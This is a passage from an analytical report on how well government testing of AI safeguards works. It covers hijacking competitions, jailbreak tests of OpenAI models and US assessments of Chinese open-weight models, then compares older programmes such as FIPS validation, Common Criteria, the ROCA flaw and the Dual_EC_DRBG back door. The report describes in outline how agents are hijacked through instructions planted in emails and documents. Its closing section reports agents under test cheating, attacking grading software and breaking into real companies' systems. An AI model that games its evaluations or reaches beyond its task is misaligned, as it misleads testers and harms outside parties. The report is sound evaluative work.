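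The overall rate was 3.2%, close to the 3.4% of the first competition. These rates don't show how much agents had improved, because the attackers' task had also changed. In most scenarios of the second competition, they also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack, which made the task harder. But it was easier in another respect, because they could read the whole conversation before writing their instructions and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually don't.

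The competition has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. New scenarios keep developers from preparing for old ones, but they also make the rounds hard to compare, since a lower success rate might only mean that the scenarios were harder. Repeating a few secret scenarios from round to round would make comparison easier.

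The competitions provide strong evidence that testing finds weaknesses, but only weak evidence that developers then fix them. Developers in the second competition received the attacks on their own models and could start fixing the weaknesses, but the organisers set out to collect attacks, not to track what the companies did next.

### How much did the government tests contribute?

Davies shares AISI's view that safeguards have become stronger because of company investment, not because models are smarter. His evidence on model capability comes from the 2025 competition. AISI compared each model's resistance to a selection of the competition's attacks with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA score account for about 10% of the variation in resistance. More capable models did slightly better on average. But *Security Challenges in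 AI Agent Deployment* describes GPT-4.5 as ten times the size of GPT-4o, and its resistance was not greater by anything close to that factor.

A low R² shows that capability explains little of the variation, but not what explains the rest. Nobody has published how much each company spends on defence, so nobody can plot spending against resistance. Davies bases his claim about investment on his team's experience with most of the leading developers. His explanation is plausible, and the gap within a single model supports it. The model is equally capable whatever the request, so capability can't explain why its biological safeguards took 30 times longer to break.

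If Davies is right, the next question is how much of that investment the government tests prompted. AISI traces the progress to three things: new safety training such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, new monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The companies created the new training and monitoring. Government testers helped improve the classifiers, but Anthropic had already decided to build them. The testers contributed most directly to finding and fixing jailbreaks, though other people were doing that work too.

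In 2025 the companies put their best safeguards on biology, which UK AISI was also testing. In 2026 both the companies and UK AISI turned to cyber. The companies may have followed the testers, or both may have reacted to what the new models could do, and the timing of the investment doesn't show which.

The contribution of government testing is clearest in the case of ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found the two flaws after OpenAI had tested and released the product, so OpenAI's own testing had missed them. CAISI's work almost certainly led OpenAI to fix them sooner, though nobody knows whether by days or years.

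The effect of UK AISI's testing is harder to judge for the biological safeguards, because OpenAI might well have learned about some of the institute's dozen or more findings another way. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns. FAR.AI also tested ChatGPT Agent and, according to VentureBeat, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours and warned that the product relied too heavily on its monitors.

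The testing of GPT-5.6 is better evidence that government testers add something to private testing. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing time on a specialised chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and 0% after repairs. Four private firms also attacked the system for more than a month with much the same inside information as UK AISI, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found. Yet UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards in every round of its own testing. The system card gives no dates for those rounds, so some may have come before the other repairs.

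By contrast, OpenAI appears to have strengthened GPT-6 Astra's safeguards without help from government testers. In September 2026 it reported results on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Astra resisted 98.2% of those in the most severe biological category, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 91.5% of the cyber ones, compared with 59%. In its account of jailbreak testing for Astra, OpenAI credits its own red team, the non-profit SecureBio and four private firms, but no government body. The White House had asked developers that same month to keep new models from the British testers, but it is unclear whether that is why OpenAI credits no government body.

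So a developer can apparently make large gains without a government test of that particular model. But these gains were measured on a fixed set of attacks, which a developer can train against. OpenAI also says it checked Astra against past jailbreaks, which presumably included the ones UK AISI had reported. If so, Astra benefited from government testing of earlier models.

OpenAI could clear up some of this by publishing how much its testers' findings overlap. For example, if UK AISI reported 12 jailbreaks, and OpenAI's staff or the private firms independently found nine of them before launch, at most three of the repairs would have depended on the government's test. OpenAI already tracks what its private testers find and whether it has fixed each problem, and it could publish the counts without revealing how the jailbreaks work.

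## Do published test results change what developers and buyers do?

OpenAI could fix the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent within a day because every copy ran on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies people have already downloaded, so a private report to the developer does little for current users. Publishing the result at least lets those users choose another model or add protections.

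Publishing test results matters especially for Chinese models because their developers disclose so little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found safety results for 31. Only nine models had results by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately, but buyers can't use results they can't see.

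### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

CAISI has published several assessments of Chinese open-weight models, one jointly with UK AISI. Only some cover the model's own security as well as its ability to carry out attacks.

| Model | Resistance to hijacking | Safeguards against misuse | Power to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Most secure model 12 times more likely than US frontier models to obey planted instructions | Most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests after a common jailbreak; US models answered 8% | Behind the best US model |
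| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Not reported | Not reported | Solved 32% of hacking puzzles; GPT-5.5 solved 71% |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | No public attack worked | Refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused to develop an exploit | About level with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Not reported | Did not stop the model from attempting attacks | Above GLM-5.2, well below the leading US models |

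The first row comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. DeepSeek's models were therefore less of a threat to other people's networks than the best American model, but riskier for whoever ran them.

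For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested whether models could be hijacked by malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office. It tried 31 public attacks on each model, picked the most effective one in practice scenarios, and scored it on new ones. None of the 31 ever hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated attacker that tailors its attempts to the model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist it longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models, though this test used only one malicious task.

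GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to respond mostly to how a request is worded. The model refused most of 30 requests that clearly stated a criminal purpose, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks where CAISI simply asked it to build working attacks from known software flaws. Even a perfect refusal score would have limited value, since anyone running an open-weight model can edit its parameters to remove the refusals.

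The British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 while Moonshot was offering it as a service but had not yet released its parameters. They used ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws are all in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% for progress towards a full attack, compared with an average of 76% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models could run code of their choice on the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

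The testers also ran Kimi K3 against a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into fully. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

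### Are the comparisons slanted?

NIST says CAISI's successor has a duty to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A body with such a mandate might not publish results that favour a Chinese company.

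In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. He has a stake in the argument because he makes models without refusals. He complains that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, looked for Chinese bias but not American bias, and used private benchmarks that outsiders can't check. The first complaint is wrong as stated, because the test included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight. But NIST's announcement gave no separate security figures for gpt-oss, so readers couldn't tell how much of DeepSeek's weakness was typical of open models.

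The GLM-5.2 report describes the methods in more detail, and the set-up affects the comparison. In the security tests, the American models kept the extra filters that their developers run around them, while the Chinese models had none because CAISI ran the bare parameters on its own servers. That is the right comparison for a company that would download GLM-5.2 and add no filter. It probably overstates the difference for a company that would add one, and it doesn't cover customers of Z.ai's own service. For the tests of attacking ability, CAISI switched off the American filters, as testers usually do to measure the worst case.

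The claim that Chinese models are months behind depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It gave each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on *θ* − *δ*. On the published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

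Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that three of the nine benchmarks account for most of this difference. GPT-5.5 led by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three, and by no more than seven on any of the others. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and two of the three were the only benchmarks in their areas, so the three counted for about half of V4 Pro's score. CAISI also ran only part of one of the three on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. On another index that Brand and Lambert cite, the gap between open and closed models is three to seven months.

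This doesn't mean CAISI chose the benchmarks to make DeepSeek look bad. CAISI says it committed to them before seeing the results, though it could still have chosen tests on which Chinese models already had a poor record. An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. CAISI's estimate is in line with the gap on private benchmarks, which are harder for a developer to train on. The drawback of private benchmarks, as Hartford pointed out, is that outsiders have to trust the tester.

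CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies. Although an American model matched the best DeepSeek model at 35% lower cost in 2025, CAISI reported that by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 did well in hijacking tests. The measurements therefore look more trustworthy than the political statements that accompanied them. UK AISI's involvement in the Kimi K3 assessment offers some further reassurance, because it has no duty to promote American technology.

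### What developers and buyers did next

DeepSeek showed little sign of responding to published test results. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found in May 2026 that low-skilled attackers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards at least 98% of the time.

Moonshot did act to limit hacking ability after the Kimi K3 assessment. Three months later it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed cyber-related material from the training data, as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The new model scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions, but it was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would push the frontier of cyber capability further. It did not publicly credit the assessment, and it faced other pressures, since fear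 of AI hacking was growing worldwide and China had just proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

Buyers seem to have cared more about price. Downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's warning that September. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely used Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. The committee also found much of this use hard to track, so some companies may have read CAISI's results and switched to other models unnoticed.

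Politicians were more receptive. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the results would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices (*AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). But politicians and buyers can't rely on regular results like these, because the centre has since stopped publishing its research.

### A test with sealed data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is meant to be a permanent public comparison of AI models. An organisation with data that nobody else has can submit it along with a task, and NIST runs models on it. Developers volunteer their models and learn how they compare with others. NIST will publish the scores on a leaderboard that names each model. The test itself is sealed to keep it out of training data and to let owners contribute data they would never publish (NIST, 2026).

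So far the platform has little to do with security. The first three tasks, listed in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so buyers can't yet use the platform to find out whether an email could take over an agent. At launch NIST had results for only one model. It hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but it warns in its *FAQs* that people shouldn't expect a model to score similarly on new tasks. It also doesn't endorse any product it tests.

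### Thirty years of face-recognition tests

NIST has used sealed data in face recognition for much longer. The US government began testing the technology in 1993, and NIST now runs the tests continuously. Developers anywhere in the world send in finished software, which NIST runs on its own computers using millions of photographs that the developers never see. The photographs come from sources such as visa applications and police files. NIST publishes the results by name.

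The software compares two photographs, produces a similarity score, and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. It can wrongly match two different people or miss a match between two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so one error rate means little without the other. NIST therefore holds the false match rate fixed and compares how often each program misses a match.

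*FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips and colleagues, 2007) reports that the best face recognition software missed 79% of true matches in 1993, 54% in 1997, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006, with false matches held at one in 1,000. Better cameras account for part of the gain, since the 2006 test used very high-resolution photographs. Searching a large database for one person is harder. NIST reported a failure rate of 4% for such searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC reported an error rate of 0.07% in NIST's test on a database of 12 million people. Most of those people were cooperative and facing a camera, and results are worse on blurred or badly lit pictures.

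NIST's tests may have recorded this progress more than they caused it. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), who ran the search tests, found that software improved far more between 2013 and 2018 than between 2010 and 2013. They attributed the later gains to deep neural networks, a technique that researchers had developed for general image recognition. NIST was testing throughout, so testing alone can't explain the difference. The tests could still have sped up the technique's adoption, because a company that kept its old software would have fallen behind its rivals in a public ranking that customers could see. The size of that effect is unknown because there is no comparable industry without such a test.

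NIST had a more distinctive role in measuring differences between demographic groups, because few others had enough photographs to do it. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When the software compared two pictures, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Many algorithms developed in China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data was partly responsible. A few of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference, so a buyer could avoid much of the problem by choosing a better algorithm. A 2022 Virginia law requires police to use software that found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups.

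Results on fake faces are less encouraging. A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. In 2025 guidance, NIST said the best software for examining a single picture could catch nearly all morphs made with a tool whose morphs it had trained on, with a 1% false alarm rate. On morphs from an unfamiliar tool, detection could fall below 40%. As with static attacks on AI agents, a good score on known fakes may not predict how well software detects new ones.

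### How British police set the threshold

The UK's National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested the live face recognition used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The system compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. In his 2023 study for the two forces, Mansfield had volunteers walk past the cameras in a crowd and measured the errors at different match thresholds.

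At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the list, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, though with so few false alerts he could have missed a modest one. At lower thresholds, the system wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often. These results gave police a reason to run the same software differently, and they now use a threshold of 0.6 or higher on the street.

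Police were less willing to accept a similar finding when acting on it gave them fewer leads. The laboratory also tested the software that forces use to search for suspects in the national police database. At a low threshold, it wrongly produced matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. In December 2025 the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates reported that police chiefs had learned of the bias the year before and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. The Home Office published the test results only after that, when it also said it had bought a replacement algorithm.

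## What did older government security-testing programmes achieve?

NIST has tested face recognition for many years, but its tests mostly measure accuracy, not resistance to attack. Governments have also spent decades testing the security of encryption products, smart cards and the software that runs power grids. Those programmes offer better evidence of what happens after a tester finds a weakness.

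### Encryption products

Since 1995, NIST and Canada's cyber security agency have run a programme that checks cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data inside a product. Modules must meet a US federal standard called FIPS 140. Federal agencies must by law use modules that pass, and NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* tells them to treat data protected by any other module as unencrypted. Many private companies and foreign governments also require validated modules.

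The vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module. The laboratory runs the encryption algorithms on inputs with known correct outputs and checks the results. It also examines the rest of the module, including how it manages keys and resists physical tampering. Government reviewers check the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate. A vendor whose module fails must fix it to get the certificate, whereas an AI developer can ignore a government tester's report.

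The laboratories found many flaws, which vendors corrected during testing. In 2002 the programme's director said that 80 of 164 modules had flaws in physical security, random-number generation or key management, and that 88 of 332 algorithms had security flaws, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). By 2011 the share of modules with flaws had risen from 49% to 61%, according to NIST's handout *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. In a companion handout, NIST put the share of flawed algorithms at 8%, compared with 27% in 2002.

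NIST concluded that without the programme, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This assumes that the vendors would never have found the flaws themselves. Some probably would have, and a vendor who expects a laboratory to check the module may check less itself. The figures also don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. But unlike the figures from the AI hijacking competitions, they include repairs as well as discoveries.

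The drop in flawed algorithms probably came from vendors testing their own work first, since NIST publishes sample inputs and outputs that anyone can use. Haney, Theofanos and colleagues (2018), in *Organizational Views of NIST Cryptographic Standards and Testing and Validation Programs*, interviewed people at 21 organisations that make products with encryption. Six built and tested their products to the FIPS requirements without seeking a certificate, so the programme influenced products it never tested.

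Vendors find it harder to prepare for the rest of the examination. One interviewee complained that vendors don't have the laboratory's tools, and called the process "test by surprise". This may be why the share of flawed modules didn't fall, although modules were also becoming more complex and NIST had introduced a new version of the standard.

Validated products can still have serious flaws. In 2010 the German security firm SySS found a vulnerability in USB drives that could give an intruder access to encrypted files. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) reported that at least three of the affected models had FIPS certificates and that NIST had begun reviewing its process.

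### Queues and patches

Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, say that validation has recently taken up to two years, while vendors of cryptographic software release new versions within weeks or months. They blame the delays on staff shortages, incomplete submissions and unclear documentation.

Most of the delay can occur before anyone reviews the module. An Amazon module spent at least 377 days in the government's queue, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a record kept by a Czech research project. It waited 329 of those days for a review to start, and the review and corrections took 48.

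The queue shrank from 244 entries in late July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), to 181 at the end of November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Some of those modules are waiting for the vendor or laboratory to respond, not for NIST. To reduce the backlog, NIST has issued some certificates that last two years instead of five, and it is automating parts of the review.

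A more serious complaint is that the programme can discourage security fixes. Seven of the 21 organisations told Haney and colleagues that a module can lose its certificate after a significant update, including one that fixes a vulnerability. One interviewee described vendors leaving a known vulnerability in place for six months to two years while the fix went through validation. Another recalled a conference speaker saying that the official advice to government departments was to install the fix anyway. Vendors there replied that they would still lose their certificates.

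The cost of repeated validation also drives away some sellers. A start-up whose product ran on many kinds of phone, computer and browser calculated that validating each release would cost more than $100,000, and decided not to sell to the government.

These interviews can't show how often vendors delay a fix, because the sample is small and most participants came through the researchers' contacts or a trade show. But the incentive to delay is real, because a vendor loses sales by patching and usually loses nothing by waiting. NIST's automation project started with complete submissions for new modules. Celi and colleagues postpone submissions that only fix a vulnerability until a later phase, even though those are the most urgent.

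### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart-card chips. More than 30 countries recognise its certificates. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The vendor first writes a Security Target, a document that lists the features to be examined and the conditions in which customers are supposed to use the product. A laboratory checks the product against that document, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. In *SoK*, Patel (2026), a former evaluator, gives the example of a vendor that lists 12 ways its device can encrypt a connection. The evaluator tries them all and finds that only nine work. Such mismatches are common because vendors copy old documents or write from a specification sheet instead of checking the product.

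Many certificates carry an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7. A higher level means the evaluators examined the product more closely and demanded more evidence from the vendor. It doesn't mean that the product has more protections, or that the evaluators looked at every part of it. The Security Target for one network camera included the assumption that attackers could never connect a device to the camera's local network, so the evaluators probably didn't test the network connection. The United States has since dropped the levels and now holds every product of a given type to the same requirements.

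### Do certified products have fewer vulnerabilities?

In *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues compared 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of published software vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 of the certified products, or about 7%. The true share is higher, because their program could match only 13% of the certificates to any product in the database, and the smart-card industry rarely reports its flaws there.

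About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification and, more surprisingly, 41% before it. Some products with vulnerabilities that were already public may have been fixed by the time they were certified, but the certification documents often don't show whether they were.

Janovsky and colleagues then left out smart cards and checked whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which is zero if two things are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The correlation between assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, too small to distinguish from zero, and the correlation with average severity was −0.28. Products that had passed more demanding evaluations therefore had about as many known vulnerabilities as the others, but somewhat less serious ones.

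This doesn't establish that evaluation made the difference. The requirements most closely linked to low severity included the vendor's system for tracking versions and components (−0.35), and the link was about as strong for the evaluators' own search for vulnerabilities (−0.34). Companies that keep careful records may simply write better software. The study also had no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it can't show how many vulnerabilities certification prevented.

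Vendors can make small changes to a certified product through a maintenance update, without a new evaluation. The researchers read 25 of these updates, all for products with a vulnerability discovered after certification. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product got its certificate. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to make sure it stayed switched off. Several vendors argued that a vulnerability was outside the certified part of the product, and gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

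### The ROCA flaw

The best-known failure of certification became public in 2017 and involved chips from the German company Infineon. Other manufacturers had built the chips into identity cards, laptops and security tokens. Some of the affected devices had FIPS certificates and Common Criteria certificates at level 5 or above.

The chips created keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and anyone who can work out the primes from it can calculate the private key. Finding the primes is impractical if the chip chooses them at random, but Infineon's code used a faster method. Every prime it produced was a multiple of a known number plus a remainder from a limited set, so an attacker could guess the remainder and calculate the rest of the prime.

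*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost $40 to $80 in rented computing time, and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. An attacker needed only the public key, not the card. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the total might be hundreds of times higher.

The weak keys encrypted and signed correctly, so an ordinary functional test would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by collecting a large number of keys from smart cards and looking for patterns, without taking the chips apart or seeing the code. A testing laboratory could have done the same. Evaluators also missed another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic code, known as EUCLEAK, for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Some products had to be recertified with new software once the flaw was public, according to heise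 online's *EUCLEAK*.

The certificates didn't help much in tracing who was at risk from ROCA either. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before telling the public. In June an Austrian health provider circulated a warning to European governments that named two certified products. Estonia's national identity cards used a different certified chip that contained the same faulty code, but the warning didn't make this clear. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government didn't learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with them. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reported that the government blocked the vulnerable cards on 3 November and issued new digital certificates for them.

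The sec-certs software later linked 16 Common Criteria certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. In a second study, *Chain of trust* (2024), Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues found about a dozen certified components that at least 10% of all certified products rely on. A mistake in evaluating one of these components can therefore affect hundreds of products.

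### The power-grid test bed

The National SCADA Test Bed is the older programme that most resembles today's voluntary AI testing. SCADA systems let operators monitor and control power grids and pipelines remotely. Engineers designed many of them for closed networks, and companies later connected them to public ones. The Department of Energy set up the test bed because vendors and utilities struggled to look for vulnerabilities in a system that was in use, or to check a security upgrade before installing it.

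Vendors and utilities could bring a system to Idaho National Laboratory, where a team ran a baseline test and gave the company a report. Under the lab's *Vendor System Vulnerability Testing Test Plan*, the company could then recommend changes to the system's settings before the full attack. The team spent from April to June 2011 looking for vulnerabilities in one Siemens system for controlling power transmission and recommending ways to reduce them.

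Idaho National Laboratory carried out 16 assessments from 2003 to 2007 and summarised them in *Common Cyber Security Vulnerabilities Observed in Control System Assessments* (2008). The weaknesses ranged from ordinary IT problems to flaws in the protocols that control equipment uses to communicate, according to the Department of Energy's *NSTB Summarizes Vulnerable Areas Commonly Found in Energy Control Systems*. The laboratory published the common problems with suggested remedies, so companies that had not taken part could check their own systems.

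These reports are good evidence that the test bed found weaknesses, but there is much less evidence that the weaknesses were fixed in the field. A vendor has to write a fix, and a utility then has to install it on equipment it may be reluctant to shut down. Recommendations to a vendor don't show that either happened. Idaho National Laboratory's *Vulnerability Analysis of Energy Delivery Systems* (2011) describes weaknesses that testers "routinely discovered" between 2003 and 2010. If testers kept finding the same kinds of weakness for seven years, the lessons from early assessments evidently weren't applied to every product, even if the companies involved fixed their own.

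Independent researchers also found badly protected equipment. eWeek's *State of SCADA Security Worries Researchers* reported that one researcher had found more than 10,000 control systems connected to the public internet, some of them in active use. Only 17% asked remote users for authorisation. Another team tested six widely used industrial controllers and found that one from General Electric had several back-door accounts and could be attacked remotely. These findings show that many systems stayed insecure while a government laboratory knew a lot about how to secure them. They don't show that the test bed failed, because the exposed systems may never have been tested there.

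### A standard with a suspected back door

A product can pass every test and still be insecure if the tests are based on a bad standard. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating the random numbers that encryption software needs to make keys. The NSA supplied it, and NIST included it in a 2006 standard.

The method uses two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes at every step. The software multiplies *s* by *Q* to produce its output, and by *P* to produce the next secret. If whoever chose the points made *P* equal to *dQ* and kept the number *d*, they could multiply an output, *sQ*, by *d* to get *dsQ*. This equals *sP*, which reveals the next secret. They could then predict every later "random" number and any key made from those numbers, while the output would look almost normal to everyone else.

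Outsiders noticed problems early. According to *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived Wikipedia article, two inventors filed a patent application in 2005 that described how such a back door would work. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, in comments to NIST that he posted on the cr.yp.to blog (2014), cited two public studies from early 2006 that had shown the generator was flawed. NIST still kept the generator in the standard after those studies.

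In September 2013 the press reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. They indicated that the NSA had become the "sole editor" of the standard and had allegedly weakened it. NIST said it would never deliberately weaken a standard, and advised people to stop using the generator. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that NIST removed the generator in April 2014.

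When an outside committee that advises NIST asked what had gone wrong, its experts blamed a lack of in-house knowledge in some areas of cryptography and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. NIST's own staff largely agreed. In *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey (2014) told fellow cryptographers that NIST had had many reasons to reject or change the generator. The agency then revised its procedures for developing standards and released the new version for public comment.

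The damage to NIST's reputation was limited. In Haney and colleagues' 2017 interviews, people at three organisations mentioned distrust of government standards. One company had designed its own encryption method, usually a riskier choice, partly because its customers didn't trust the official ones. Yet the organisations in all but one of the 21 interviews still used NIST's cryptographic publications. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) still describe NIST as a successful international supplier of strong cryptography.

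The Dual_EC_DRBG affair matters for AI testing because CAISSI has instructions to work with the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. The NSA knows a lot about cyber attacks, but it also has an interest in being able to break into foreign systems. CAISSI needs enough expertise of its own to notice if the NSA's advice serves that interest, which will be difficult for a small centre that is losing senior staff. Outside researchers found the problems with Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published it, but they couldn't check a classified AI test in the same way.

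### What carries over to AI

The evidence of repairs is strongest for the FIPS programme and some of the weakest for the test bed, probably because vendors needed a FIPS certificate to sell to the government but had no similar incentive to act on Idaho's advice. Current AI testing is closer to the test bed. Governments could change this by buying only models that had passed a test, though this would influence developers less if most of their revenue came from other customers.

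A certificate for one fixed version would suit AI badly. Patel lists AI among the technologies that strain Common Criteria for this reason. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra in about five months. If GPT-5.5 had waited as long as Amazon's encryption module, it would still have been in the queue for a certificate when Astra appeared. Developers can also change a filter overnight without releasing a new model. One of Haney and colleagues' interviewees suggested certifying a vendor's process for issuing updates along with the product, with a quick check of each fix. That might work for AI safeguards if the developer could install an urgent fix first and have it checked afterwards.

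Encryption algorithms are also easier to grade than AI agents, because for a given input the output is either right or wrong. An agent may resist an attack once and fall for the same attack later. If a laboratory makes 1,000 independent attempts to hijack an agent and all of them fail, it can be about 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than 0.3% of the time. But at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts could still expect about three successes. Someone therefore has to decide what success rate is acceptable and against which attackers, which the algorithm tests never required.

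Repairs to AI models are also less final. Once Infineon changed how its chips generated primes, new keys no longer had the ROCA flaw. After OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported in GPT-5.6, the testers still expected to find similar ones. Fixing one software bug doesn't prevent the next, and Idaho's testers kept finding familiar kinds of weakness for years. But a programmer can usually point to the faulty line of code and show that it has gone, while an AI developer can't do that for a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. An AI certificate would therefore need to expire sooner or be accompanied by regular testing with new attacks.

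Estonia's trouble with the ROCA flaw could easily recur with AI, because many companies build products on the same few models. If a tester finds a way to hijack one model, the developer may know its direct customers but not the hospitals or banks that use those customers' products. A public record of which model each product runs on would let those hospitals and banks find out whether they were affected. The sec-certs researchers had to reconstruct such a record from thousands of PDF files, years after the certificates were issued.

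## When do tests mislead or cause harm themselves?

Unlike a chip, an AI agent can interfere with its own test. It may look up the answers online, attack the software that grades it, or reach computers unrelated to the test. Cheating is one of several reasons a test can give a wrong result. In 2026 it also harmed outsiders, when agents under test broke into real companies' systems.

### Which way a test can err

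A developer may release a system with weak protections if a wrong test result makes it look safer than it is, or hold back a useful product if the result makes it look more dangerous. The same mistake can have either effect, depending on the test. For example, a model whose training data included the test material will score too high on a test of hacking skill, which makes it seem more dangerous than it is. It will also score too high on a test of resistance to known attacks, which makes it seem safer than it is.

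| Source of error | Test of hacking skill | Test of resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Testers count cheating as success | Looks too dangerous | Seldom arises |
| Training data included the test material | Looks too dangerous | Looks too safe |
| Testers bring too little skill or effort | Looks too safe | Looks too safe |
| Model recognises the test | Could go either way | Could go either way |
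| Developer changes the product afterwards | Could go either way | Could go either way |

### Agents that cheat

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a tool that CAISI built to search its old test transcripts for cheating. A transcript records what an agent wrote and did during a run. CAISI counts it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what the testers wanted to measure and the task they built, even if the model breaks no explicit rule.

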